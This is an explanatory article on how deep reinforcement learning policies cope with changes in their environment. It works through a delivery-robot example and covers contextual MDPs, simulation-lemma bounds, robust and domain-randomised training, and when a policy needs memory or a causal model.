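# How deep reinforcement learning policies cope when their environment changes

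## Learned policies and the ways an environment can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action, such as a steering angle. It then receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that its actions earn more reward.

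The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards from the current step onwards. Most algorithms count later rewards for less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% of its full value when γ = 0.99 and almost nothing when γ = 0.9. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that have no fixed end, and it determines how much distant rewards count in training.

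A policy trained with deep reinforcement learning can be excellent in its training conditions and useless in slightly different ones, or it can carry over to new conditions with hardly any loss in performance. The outcome depends a good deal on what has changed.

### States and observations

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines an MDP as having five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A state therefore has to include everything about the present that matters for the future,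 such as a wheeled robot's speed as well as its position.

Agents in the real world seldom see the whole state. A satellite receiver may give a robot's position but not its heading (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*), and a camera image of a pavement may not show how slippery it is. The partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers such cases by adding an observation function, which generates the agent's observations from the true state. The policy then has to choose actions using the latest observation or a history of observations.

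### How training produces a map from observations to actions

Model-free training improves the policy from experienced rewards, without predicting what actions will do. A typical algorithm starts with random weights, so the network gives each action an arbitrary probability. The agent runs for a few thousand steps while the algorithm records every observation, action and reward. The algorithm then compares the return that followed each action with an estimate of the usual return from that point. It adjusts the weights to make actions more probable if their return exceeded the estimate and less probable otherwise, then runs the agent again. Other model-free methods learn a score for each action and take the one with the highest score. In either case, the trained policy is a function that takes an observation and returns an action.

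Model predictive control (MPC) chooses actions by planning with a model of the dynamics, such as the equations of motion of a robot arm. At every step, the controller searches for a short sequence of actions that should work well according to the model, carries out the first one, measures the resulting state, and searches again. If the arm picks up a heavier load, an engineer can update the plans by changing one number in the model, whereas a model-free policy has no such number. But someone or something has to determine the new load, and MPC also needs a good estimate of the current state and enough computing time to finish the search before the next action is due. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, advises using MPC for as much of a task as those conditions allow and learning for the rest, such as acting directly from observations where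 reliable state estimation is difficult.

A world model is also a predictor, but a network learns it from data. Given what the agent has observed and a candidate action, it predicts the next observation and reward. A separate planner or policy chooses the actions. A planner can search through the model's predictions, as in MPC, and a policy can train on them.

"End-to-end" describes how much of the job one network does. Robot designers have traditionally divided the work. An estimator turns sensor readings into an estimate of the state, a planner picks a path, and a controller turns the path into motor commands. In the drone that Gammelli and colleagues use as an illustration, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the planner about 10 times and the flight controller about 200 times. An end-to-end policy replaces the whole chain with one trained network. Levine, Finn and colleagues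 (2015) built a well-known early example in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, with 92,000 weights between raw camera images and the torques at a robot's motors, and tested it on jobs such as screwing a cap onto a bottle. They used a hybrid training method, in which a simpler reinforcement learning method supplied examples and the network learned from them by supervised learning. A purely model-free policy can also take its input from a separate state estimator, so the labels "end-to-end" and "model-free" are independent.

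When conditions change, an engineer can often find and repair the part of a pipeline that broke, but a single network has no separate parts to repair. Lee similarly notes that policies that work from estimated states are easier to debug, but adds that an end-to-end policy can avoid a brittle hand-designed estimator. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026), a paper on vision-guided control, describes modular designs, such as these pipelines, as dominant in agile flight, autonomous driving and legged locomotion.

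### Contexts and the generalisation gap

An ordinary MDP describes a single environment, so it cannot represent a change from one environment to another. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) addresses this with a family of MDPs, one for each value of a variable called the context. The context stays fixed during an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) and differs between episodes. The paper's example is a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device, so each visitor is in effect a slightly different environment. In the version that Kirk and colleagues use, the context can alter the transitions, rewards, starting states and observation function, but not the set of actions.

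Take an imaginary delivery robot. An end-to-end policy reads one camera image at a time and sets the wheel speeds. Training covers 200 streets in one town, in dry summer weather, with 5 kg parcels, and the reward comes from reaching a parcel locker at the end of the street. Each street is a context. Suppose the policy earns an average return of 90 on the training streets and 60 on streets it has never met. The generalisation gap is the difference:

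gap = average return in training contexts − average return in unseen contexts = 90 − 60 = 30

A policy can have a small gap and still perform badly. A second policy that earns 50 on the old streets and 48 on the new ones has a gap of only 2, but it does worse than the first on both. A robot that moves at random has a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap alongside test performance. The gap can also mislead if the test streets are easier or harder than the training streets.

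A gap between training and test performance can appear even when the town has not changed. If the 200 streets are a random sample of the town's streets and the test uses the rest, the training and test contexts come from the same distribution. But training raises average performance on the sampled streets, and if there are few enough of them, a network can do that by memorising them. The streets of a mountain village, by contrast, lie outside the training distribution altogether. An intermediate case arises if the robot carried heavy parcels only on flat streets and light ones only on hills during training. A heavy parcel on a hill then combines two familiar values in an unfamiliar way. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation and distinguish it from extrapolation, where some value goes beyond anything seen in training.

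How far a policy can generalise beyond its training contexts depends on what the contexts have in common. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) note in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* that generalising from a few contexts is impossible without some prior structure. For example, the form of the equations of motion might be known, with only the values of friction and mass unknown.

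All of this concerns zero-shot testing, in which the policy gets no further training in the new conditions, rather than adaptation, in which learning continues after the change. Kirk and colleagues defend the zero-shot setting because deep reinforcement learning often needs too much experience, and takes too many risks, to learn once deployed. A policy that keeps changing would also need its safety checks repeated after every update. A network with memory can adjust its behaviour within an episode while its weights stay fixed. Kirk and colleagues allow this under zero-shot testing, but Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, count some such methods as adaptation.

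### Has the right action changed, or only the view of it?

One explanation for the robot's failure in new conditions is that the correct action has changed. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that a fair test of generalisation should rule this out by ensuring that a single policy is optimal in every training and test environment. New wall textures in a game satisfy this principle because the best move does not depend on them. A change in gravity that the policy cannot observe violates the principle, because the correct action may change with it.

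In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) show that for any two contexts, either one policy is optimal in both, or there is a "conflict state" where the optimal policies for the two contexts differ. They start with the best policy for the first context and replace its actions in states that only the second context can reach with the best actions for that context. The resulting policy is optimal in both contexts unless both can reach a state where they require different actions.

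Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a very simple example. Context and action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. If both contexts are equally likely and the agent cannot see the context, every policy earns 0.5 on average. A bigger network or longer training will not help, because the agent would still lack information about the context.

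The other explanation is that the correct action is unchanged but the network no longer outputs it. The new input may be unlike anything in training, so nothing constrained the weights to give a sensible output for it. Or the network may have relied on a shortcut, a cue that accompanied the right action in training but was not the reason for it. In either case a good policy exists, and more varied training may find it.

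### One delivery robot, five changes

An environment can change only in appearance. In winter, the light is low and the house fronts may have been repainted, but the corner is in the same place and the robot should still turn there. The old map could still be right, but the robot may not recognise the corner, which is a serious concern. Wibowo and colleagues compiled results for Adroit, a set of simulated robot-hand tasks, in which policies trained from images were tested with new colours and table textures. The required hand movements had not changed, but the success rate of one method, VRL3, fell from about 90% to zero, and that of another, PIE-G, fell from about 86% to 65% on the easier version.

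If the robot moves to streets with bends and benches in new places, the layout has changed, and whether its policy still works depends on what it learned in training. A policy that keeps to the pavement and steers round obstacles can still work, provided the camera shows enough of the street. A policy that turns left after the red postbox will be wrong as soon as the postbox is somewhere else, even though the two may score identically on the old streets. In driving-simulator results that Wibowo and colleagues also compiled, seven methods were trained on highways and then tested on roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels. Six of them lost more than 80% of their return. The seventh lost 58%, but it also had the lowest training score, which again shows that a smaller generalisation gap can be misleading when training performance is poor.

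A change in dynamics affects how the robot moves but not what its camera shows. If the robot carries 15 kg instead of 5 kg, the camera image is the same but the stopping distance is longer, so where the robot could once travel two more metres before braking, it may now have to brake at once. A policy whose only input is the current image cannot be optimal for both loads. It can always brake early, which is safe with the heavy parcel but needlessly slow with the light one.

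Benjamins and colleagues measured how much such a compromise reduces performance on CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained one general agent on 64 different pole lengths without telling it the length, and a specialist agent for each length. The general agent completed around 40% fewer episodes than the specialists. A load sensor, or a memory of how the wheels responded to the last few commands, could supply the information missing from the robot's single image. But extra information may not always help in practice. When the same researchers gave agents the pendulum length in a similar task, average performance hardly changed. Not every physical change creates a conflict either, since a few extra grams may not change the best action.

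Sensor changes are hard to classify because the two explanations overlap. Suppose a repair leaves the camera image mirrored. The street is the same, and so is the correct movement at every point along it, but the correct response to the image has reversed. A kerb that appears on the right is actually on the left, and the old map steers straight for it. By contrast, a smear of dirt over the sky in the image hides nothing the robot needs, so the old map could remain right.

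Some sensor faults produce observations that look normal. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera is accurate. Later, it starts on the left only 30% of the time and its camera is mirrored. Its first observation is "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so the fault can show only once the agent moves.

Finally, the goal can change. For example, the parcels might now have to go to the shop opposite the locker. The images and physics stay the same, but the correct action at the end of the street is reversed. The old policy will choose the wrong action there, however well the network recognises the scene. Because the image does not reveal the new destination, no policy that sees only the image can serve both goals. The usual remedy is a goal-conditioned policy, which receives the destination as an extra input. Such a policy must also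 generalise across goals, and Lee warns that it can fail abruptly on goals outside the region that training covered.

Real environments rarely change in only one way. Snow, for example, changes both how a street looks and how slippery it is. Researchers also classify changes differently. Kirk and colleagues count visual changes as variation in the observation function, whereas Wibowo and colleagues treat a repainted wall as a change in the starting state and reserve the observation category for changes to the camera itself. Wibowo and colleagues also add a category outside the environment for changes in how the network runs, such as lower numerical precision.

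Methods that handle one kind of change well can handle another badly. On the harder Adroit tests, PIE-G kept a 60% success rate under new colours but only 16% under a new camera view. Another method, SGQN, scored 32% under new colours and 51% under a new camera view. Calling a policy robust therefore means little without specifying the change. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed benchmarks, the available tests also covered changes in layout and observations much better than changes in dynamics. Of the 55 test environments in their survey, 42 varied the starting state, which includes the layout, and 29 varied the observations, but only 19 varied the dynamics, and just one varied the dynamics alone.

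## Theory of how much a fixed policy loses when the world shifts

A small change in the physics can make a fixed policy lose almost none of its return or almost all of it. Theory gives an upper bound on this loss that depends only on the size of the change and the discount factor. The bound has to hold for every policy in every MDP, including the most fragile policies, so policies that correct their own errors often lose far less than the bound.

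### The simulation lemma

The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002 in work on exploration. They wanted to know how far an agent could trust an imperfect model of its environment, but the same mathematics applies when comparing a training environment with a changed one.

The lemma concerns a policy's value, which is its expected return from a given state. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the reward for a given state and action stays the same after the change. The value is then at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99.

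The lemma measures the change by total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. If the delivery robot's wheels slip 2% of the time on a dry street and 5% on a wet one, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.03. Let d be the largest such distance over all states and actions.

Now write V for the policy's value in the old world and V′ for its value in the new one. In each world, the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state (the Bellman equation). Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards and leaves

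V(s) − V′(s) = γ(E_old[V] − E_new[V]) + γE_new[V − V′]

where E_old and E_new are averages over the next state in the old and new worlds. The first term is the effect of a single altered step. At worst, a share d of the probability moves from a state worth 1/(1 − γ) to a state worth nothing, which changes the average by d/(1 − γ). The second term is the gap that remains from the next state onwards, and it cannot exceed γ times the largest gap at any state, Δ. So

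Δ ≤ γd/(1 − γ) + γΔ, which rearranges to Δ ≤ γd/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much a single bad step can reduce the return, and the other reflects how many steps could go wrong. Policies that look further ahead can therefore lose more from the same small change. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.001, the bound on the loss is 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001 = 9.9 out of a possible 100. With γ = 0.9, the same change can reduce the return by at most 0.09 out of a possible 10, which is less than 1%.

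### A rare crash comes close to the bound

A loss of 9.9% from a change of 0.1% may look too pessimistic, but some worlds come close to it. Take a policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step, so that its value is 100. The new world adds a 0.001 chance per step of a permanent crash, after which every reward is 0. The policy's value becomes

1/(1 − γ(1 − d)) = 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 91.0

The loss is about 9.0, so no bound that holds for all MDPs could be much lower than 9.9 here.

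At d = 0.01, however, the bound is 99 out of 100, which rules out almost nothing. At d = 0.02 it is 198, more than the policy had to lose. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why. The standard proof in effect lets another d of the probability go astray at every step, so after 100 steps at d = 0.02 it has misplaced 200% of it. A robot can only crash permanently once. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two worlds' state distributions still overlap, which is at least (1 − d)ᵗ after t steps. With unchanged rewards, this gives

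Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d))

The loss in the crash world equals this limit exactly, so nobody can tighten the limit without assuming more about the environment. At d = 0.01, the limit allows a loss of 49.7 out of 100, which is half the standard bound but still large for a 1% change. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from better objectives for training simulators, because sharper analysis of the gap can add little.

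All these figures compare one policy's value in two worlds. Comparing the old policy with the best policy for the new world may be more useful. Lobel and Parr show that a policy optimal before the change falls short of the new optimum by at most twice their bound, or about 18 out of 100 at d = 0.001.

The bound also counts changes in states the policy never visits. A pothole outside the robot's route raises d but does no harm. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version that averages the change over the states and actions the policy encounters, but its constant is twice as large.

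A more serious problem is that total variation does not take into account how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a command used to move the robot exactly 1.00 m and now moves it exactly 1.01 m. The two outcomes do not overlap, so d = 1, the same value as if the robot now moved 1 km. Randomness in the movement reduces d, but the bounds can still be large. If the distance travelled follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, a shift of 1 cm gives d ≈ 0.04. The standard bound on the loss is then nearly 400, although the largest possible loss is 100, and even Lobel and Parr's exact limit is about 80.

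### The same argument for noisy sensors

Sensor noise changes the network's inputs, and therefore the actions it chooses, but not the environment's dynamics. Let e be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the policy's action distributions with clean and noisy readings. Assume the noise is drawn independently at every step.

Choosing a different action for one step can cost at most 1/(1 − γ), the entire value of an episode. A shift of e in the action probabilities therefore costs at most e/(1 − γ) at that step, and the rest of the argument goes through as before:

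Δ ≤ e/(1 − γ) + γΔ, so Δ ≤ e/(1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.99 and e = 0.001, the bound is 10 out of 100, slightly higher than 9.9 because a wrong action can reduce the immediate reward as well as later ones. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) derives a similar bound for deliberate attacks on observations, with a constant about twice as large.

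Unlike d, e depends on the network as well as on the change. A slight blur in the image barely alters the action probabilities if they vary smoothly with the input, but it can push e close to 1 if the policy switches from left to right because of a few pixels. The measure is again crude for continuous actions. For a policy with no randomness, steering at 10.1° instead of 10° counts as a complete change of action.

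### Why feedback often does much better

Both bounds allow for the worst case, in which the policy never recovers from a mistake. Many mistakes are easy to undo, though. For example, a robot that drifts a centimetre off its line can detect the drift and steer back.

A one-line model shows how much this matters. Let x be the robot's distance from the centre of the pavement, u its steering correction, and b how strongly the wheels respond:

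x′ = x + bu

The policy is u = −kx, where the gain k sets how hard the robot steers back. Under this policy, x′ = (1 − bk)x, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − bk. If b = 1 in training, the ideal gain is k = 1, which removes the whole error in one step. The table shows how the robot's error changes from a starting value of 10 cm when b changes and the policy stays at k = 1.

| Wheel response b | Error multiplier | Error at successive steps (cm) |
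|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 |
| 2 | −1 | 10, −10, 10, −10 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 |

The error shrinks toward zero for any b between 0 and 2. At b = 2 the robot swings from side to side forever, and at b = 2.5 each swing is 1.5 times as large as the last.

To compare this with the bound, suppose the reward at each step is 1 minus the error in metres, with a minimum of 0, and γ = 0.99. Starting 10 cm off centre, the policy earns 99.9 when b = 1, 99.8 when b = 1.5 and only 3.8 when b = 2.5. The simulation lemma gives the same bound of 9,900 for the harmless change to b = 1.5 and the ruinous change to b = 2.5, because this model has no randomness and so d = 1 in both cases.

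The policy tolerates b = 1.5 because it measures the error again at every step. A robot that replayed its steering commands from training would overshoot to 5 cm on the other side and stay there. Feedback also limits how much small disturbances accumulate. If each step multiplies the error by 0.5 and a gust of wind then adds at most 1 cm, the total effect of the wind never exceeds 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 cm. Without feedback, 100 gusts of 1 cm in the same direction would push the robot a metre off course.

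Control theorists have a general version of this idea for nonlinear systems, called contraction. Under a contracting policy, trajectories that start in different places converge exponentially, given a suitable way of measuring the distance between them. Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, build contraction into training. They fit an approximate model of the dynamics, then train one network to produce the distance measure and another to act, with rewards based on that measure. They report that their method tracked paths better than comparison methods and was robust to errors in the approximate model, in tests in simulation and on wheeled, flapping-wing and six-legged robots.

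Feedback can also make things worse. If the delivery robot's camera image is mirrored, the robot sees −x instead of x and steers away from the centre. The multiplier becomes 1 + bk, which exceeds 1 for any positive b and k. A negative gain would correct the steering when the image is mirrored but would steer the robot away from the centre when it is normal, so no single fixed gain can handle both cases.

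### Average-case and worst-case objectives

Suppose a designer knows only that b will lie somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5. A gain of 1 fails at the top of the range. A lower gain is safer there but corrects errors more slowly at the bottom. The best compromise makes the two extremes equally bad:

1 − 0.5k = 2.5k − 1, so k = 2/3

With this gain, the error shrinks to at most two-thirds of its size at every step, whatever b is. The drawback is that if b is 1, the robot removes only two-thirds of the error at each step, while a gain chosen for that value would remove all of it.

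A policy with a memory of its last step can avoid most of this compromise. It can calculate b = (x′ − x)/u from the robot's last movement, then use a gain of 1/b to remove the remaining error in one step. This works only if b stays constant, the measurements are accurate and the last correction was not zero.

Choosing k = 2/3 optimises the worst case. Domain randomisation, a common training method in robotics, instead trains the policy in many simulated variants of the environment, with properties such as friction and mass drawn at random, and maximises the mean return across them.

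The two objectives can recommend different policies. Suppose b is usually 1 but occasionally 2.5, and the designer must choose between the two gains under the same reward as before. A gain of k = 1 yields 99.9 in the usual world and 3.8 in the rare one, while k = 2/3 yields about 99.85 and 99.7. The average is higher for k = 2/3 if the rare world occurs more than about once in 2,000 times. If it is rarer than that, averaging favours k = 1, even though that gain does very badly when b = 2.5. The worst-case objective favours k = 2/3 however rare that world is.

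This also depends on the reward having a lower bound. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies costs that grow with the square of the error, without limit. If a controller gain fails to stabilise a non-negligible share of the sampled systems, its average cost is infinite, so minimising the average also requires stabilising nearly all of them.

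For MDPs, the modern treatment of the worst-case objective dates from Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), although the idea goes back at least to 1973. In a robust MDP, the designer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition functions that might turn out to be true, then looks for the policy with the best guaranteed return:

maximise over policies π: the minimum over P in 𝒫 of the expected return of π under P

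This is like a game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary then picks the physics. It is very hard to solve in general. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that even finding the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes how Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui got round this, with an assumption called rectangularity. It lets the adversary choose the transition probabilities for each state and action separately, without having to be consistent across them. The problem then breaks up into one small problem per state:

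V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × min over P of E_P[V(s′)]]

A computer can start from any guess for V and apply this equation repeatedly until the values settle. The policy's guarantee depends on how likely the uncertainty set is to contain the true dynamics. Grand-Clément notes that if this chance is 95%, the policy has at least a 95% chance of earning at least its calculated worst-case return.

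Rectangularity makes the calculation possible but also makes the adversary unrealistically strong. A real parcel weighs the same at every corner, but under rectangularity the adversary can make it heavy where the robot needs to brake and light where it needs grip. Grand-Clément shows that a policy that is optimal against such an adversary is also optimal if the adversary can change the dynamics at every step. Remembering the past then has no benefit, so the method doesn't reward a policy for working out b, which would be the obvious thing to do if b is fixed.

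### The cost of caution and attempts to reduce it

A wider uncertainty set makes the policy more conservative. If b could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10, the best fixed gain drops to about 0.2. In the ordinary world, where b = 1, the robot then takes 21 steps to reduce an error to 1% of its original size, compared with 5 steps for k = 2/3 and one step for k = 1.

Caution is most useful when data are scarce. Fujinami and colleagues compare three ways of designing a controller for a linear system whose parameters are estimated from a limited number of experiments. The simplest treats the estimates as exact. In their example, the error is multiplied by 1.05 at each step if left alone, but the estimated multiplier is 1.01. The resulting controller subtracts 0.0424 times the error at each step, which leaves a multiplier of about 1.008, so the error keeps growing. A worst-case design avoids this because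 a single gain can stabilise every system with a multiplier from 0.3 to 1.8.

The advantage fades with more data. Fujinami and colleagues prove that domain randomisation, with a suitable spread around the estimates, eventually improves at the best possible rate. Their guarantee for worst-case design is weaker, and they conjecture that this is unavoidable. In a simulated three-dimensional system, both cautious methods achieved stability with fewer experiments than the simple one, and domain randomisation then overtook worst-case design. This is good evidence for domain randomisation as a compromise between the simple method and worst-case design, though the theorems cover linear systems and not neural networks.

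A robust policy can sometimes be made less cautious without weakening its worst-case guarantee. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) points out that wind does not respond to a drone's control policy, so treating it as an opponent can be too pessimistic. The paper also shows that the worst-case objective can fail to separate good policies from bad ones. In its example, an agent waits in a state with no reward and tries to reach one that gives a reward. One action succeeds with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is unknown and may be zero. In the worst case ξ = 0 and neither action ever works, so every policy counts as optimal, including one that always picks the worse action. To break such ties, the paper's algorithm selects, from the policies with the best worst case, one that no other policy can match in every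 possible environment and beat in at least one. This keeps the full worst-case guarantee and takes little extra computation, but it can help only when there is a tie.

Other methods limit the adversary's power during training. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (2021), Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues let an adversary change the next state very slightly, then tested the trained policies with altered body mass and friction. Policies for three simulated walking and hopping robots coped with a wider range of changes and lost little performance under normal conditions. The method did not help two other robots, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The researchers had trouble finding one limit on the adversary that suited every robot.

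*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) makes the degree of pessimism adjustable. Its method, RAPO, trains across a set of simulators with different physical parameters and gives more weight to those where the policy is doing badly. If the weights start equal, a simulator where the policy's estimated value is h gets a new weight proportional to exp(−βh). With β = 0, all the simulators count equally, as in ordinary domain randomisation, while a very large β puts almost all the weight on the worst one. If the estimated values in three simulators are 90, 80 and 40, then β = 0.05 gives them weights of about 7%, 11% and 82%. RAPO chooses β so that the weights stay within a set distance of the original ones. A second network controls how pessimistic the training is about individual steps.

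The RAPO experiments used a simulated drone carrying a load on a cable. Training covered loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m. The shifted test used a 0.5 kg load on a 1 m cable, with disturbances up to twice as strong. The comparison methods all build on standard model-free training. PPO, a widely used algorithm, was the baseline. EPOpt concentrates on the worst fraction of the sampled simulators, and RARL trains the policy against an opponent that disturbs it.

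| Training method | Crashes, shifted conditions | Tracking error, shifted conditions (cm) | Tracking error, familiar conditions (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

As cautious methods usually do, EPOpt and RARL track less accurately than plain PPO in familiar conditions. RAPO loses almost no accuracy there and also does best after the shift. The error figures leave out flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed most look better than they are. The crash rates come from only 20 episodes, so RAPO's true rate could still be above 10%.

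## Theory of what a policy must remember or represent to cope with change

The robust training methods described so far look for one rule that is good enough in all the conditions the policy might meet. A policy can also identify its current conditions and act accordingly, as the delivery robot could by working out b from its last movement. Since 2021, researchers have proved several results about when a policy needs to do this and how much information about its environment it must then carry.

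### A new environment is partly hidden even in full view

The robot is missing information when its load changes and its camera cannot show the difference. Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that information is also missing when the agent can see everything. One of their examples is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or it can read the zoo's map, which marks the otters clearly. The network learns to read the map of every training zoo correctly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map. If that happens more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would have been better.

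The map contains the answer, so by the usual definition the task is fully observed. But many ways of reading maps fit all the training zoos and disagree about new ones, and nothing in the training data settles which is right. Ghosh and colleagues treat the true environment as a hidden variable. Let D be the training experience and P(M | D) the probability that M is the true environment, given that experience. The best policy π for an unseen environment maximises

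average, over M drawn from P(M | D), of the return of π in M

This is a POMDP in which M is drawn at random at the start of an episode and the agent never observes it directly. The paper calls it the epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, not from randomness in the environment. The objective resembles that of domain randomisation, but there a designer chooses the range of environments, while here the range consists of the environments consistent with the training data. Training on more contexts narrows this range, but a finite number will usually leave some uncertainty about M.

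### A guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a game in which the agent sees a picture and keeps guessing the label until it answers correctly. Suppose that, given the training data, an unfamiliar picture has a 0.6 probability of being a shirt and a 0.4 probability of being a coat.

If the agent had only one guess, as in ordinary image classification, it should say "shirt" and would be right 60% of the time. When it can guess repeatedly, the same policy never finishes in the other 40% of cases. The picture looks the same after a wrong answer, so a policy with neither memory nor randomness gives that answer again. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, points out that even completely random guessing would eventually find the right answer.

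A memoryless policy can escape by choosing at random. If it says "shirt" with probability q each time, it needs 1/q guesses on average when the picture shows a shirt and 1/(1 − q) when it shows a coat. Overall,

average number of guesses = 0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q)

The minimum occurs when the policy chooses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. Here √0.6 ≈ 0.775 and √0.4 ≈ 0.632, so q ≈ 0.55. A policy with memory can rule out a label that has failed, so it needs 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 guesses on average.

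| Policy | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | Never finishes in 40% of cases |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 2 |
| "Shirt" 60% of the time | 2 |
| "Shirt" 55% of the time (best without memory) | 1.98 |
| "Shirt", then "coat" (with memory) | 1.4 |

Fine-tuning the randomness hardly helps here, while remembering one guess cuts the time by almost a third. Even if "shirt" has a probability of 0.99, a deterministic policy that always guesses it fails forever in 1% of cases, so its average number of guesses is infinite and a coin toss does better. The best memoryless policy guesses the 1% label about 9% of the time and needs 1.2 guesses on average. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that a policy can be optimal in nearly all the environments that fit the training data and still do worse on average than acting at random.

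The example depends on the agent facing exactly the same scene after a failure. If a wrong choice leaves a visible trace, such as an open door, the agent can see what it has already tried and does not need to remember it. The uncertainty also does not matter if one policy is optimal in every environment that fits the data.

Giving the network a memory may not be enough, because ordinary training may never teach the policy to use it. In a task where the policy can keep guessing a picture's label, a network that labels every training picture correctly at the first attempt never needs a second guess, so it earns no extra reward for ruling out failed labels. Many algorithms reward randomness, but Rahme notes that adding the same amount everywhere is wasteful, since a policy should hedge only where it is unsure.

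LEEP, a method from Ghosh and colleagues, estimates where that is by training several policies on different subsets of the training contexts and combining them. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the policies gives it, then rescales these values to sum to 1. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the combined policy chooses each with equal probability. If the policies agree, it follows them. LEEP generalised better than standard training on Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, even though its policies have no memory.

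### Adapting to many shifts requires a causal model

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model records which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. For example, gritted pavements are often icy because cold weather causes ice and leads people to spread grit. An agent with a causal model of this would correctly predict that spreading grit on a warm day produces no ice, whereas an agent that had learned only the correlation between grit and ice might not.

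The theorem measures performance by regret, the difference between the best achievable expected reward under given conditions and the expected reward of the agent's policy. It assumes that the agent receives a description of each shift and responds with a policy whose regret is at most δ. This must hold for all local interventions, which fix a variable at some value or remap its values regardless of the other variables, and for all random mixtures of these interventions. The agent's policies alone are then enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the reward. The model is exact when δ = 0, and its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

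A small example shows how behaviour can reveal a probability. Before setting out, the delivery robot must choose between a lane and the main road. The lane is worth 1 if it is clear and 0 if it is icy, and the main road is always worth 0.5. The robot should therefore take the lane only if the probability of ice is below 0.5. Let p be the usual probability of ice, which the observer wants to discover. The observer tells the robot that, with probability q, someone has hosed the lane and frozen it. The probability of ice is now q + (1 − q)p. As q rises from 0, an optimal robot switches to the main road when this reaches 0.5. If the switch comes at q = 0.375, then

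0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2

The observer can find out how cold affects ice by repeating the questions with the temperature forced below freezing. The proof works backwards in this way from the reward to its causes, then to their causes. An imperfect robot gives a less precise answer. If it may lose up to 0.05 through a poor choice, it could switch anywhere between q ≈ 0.31 and q ≈ 0.44, so the observer's estimate of p could be between about 0.11 and 0.27.

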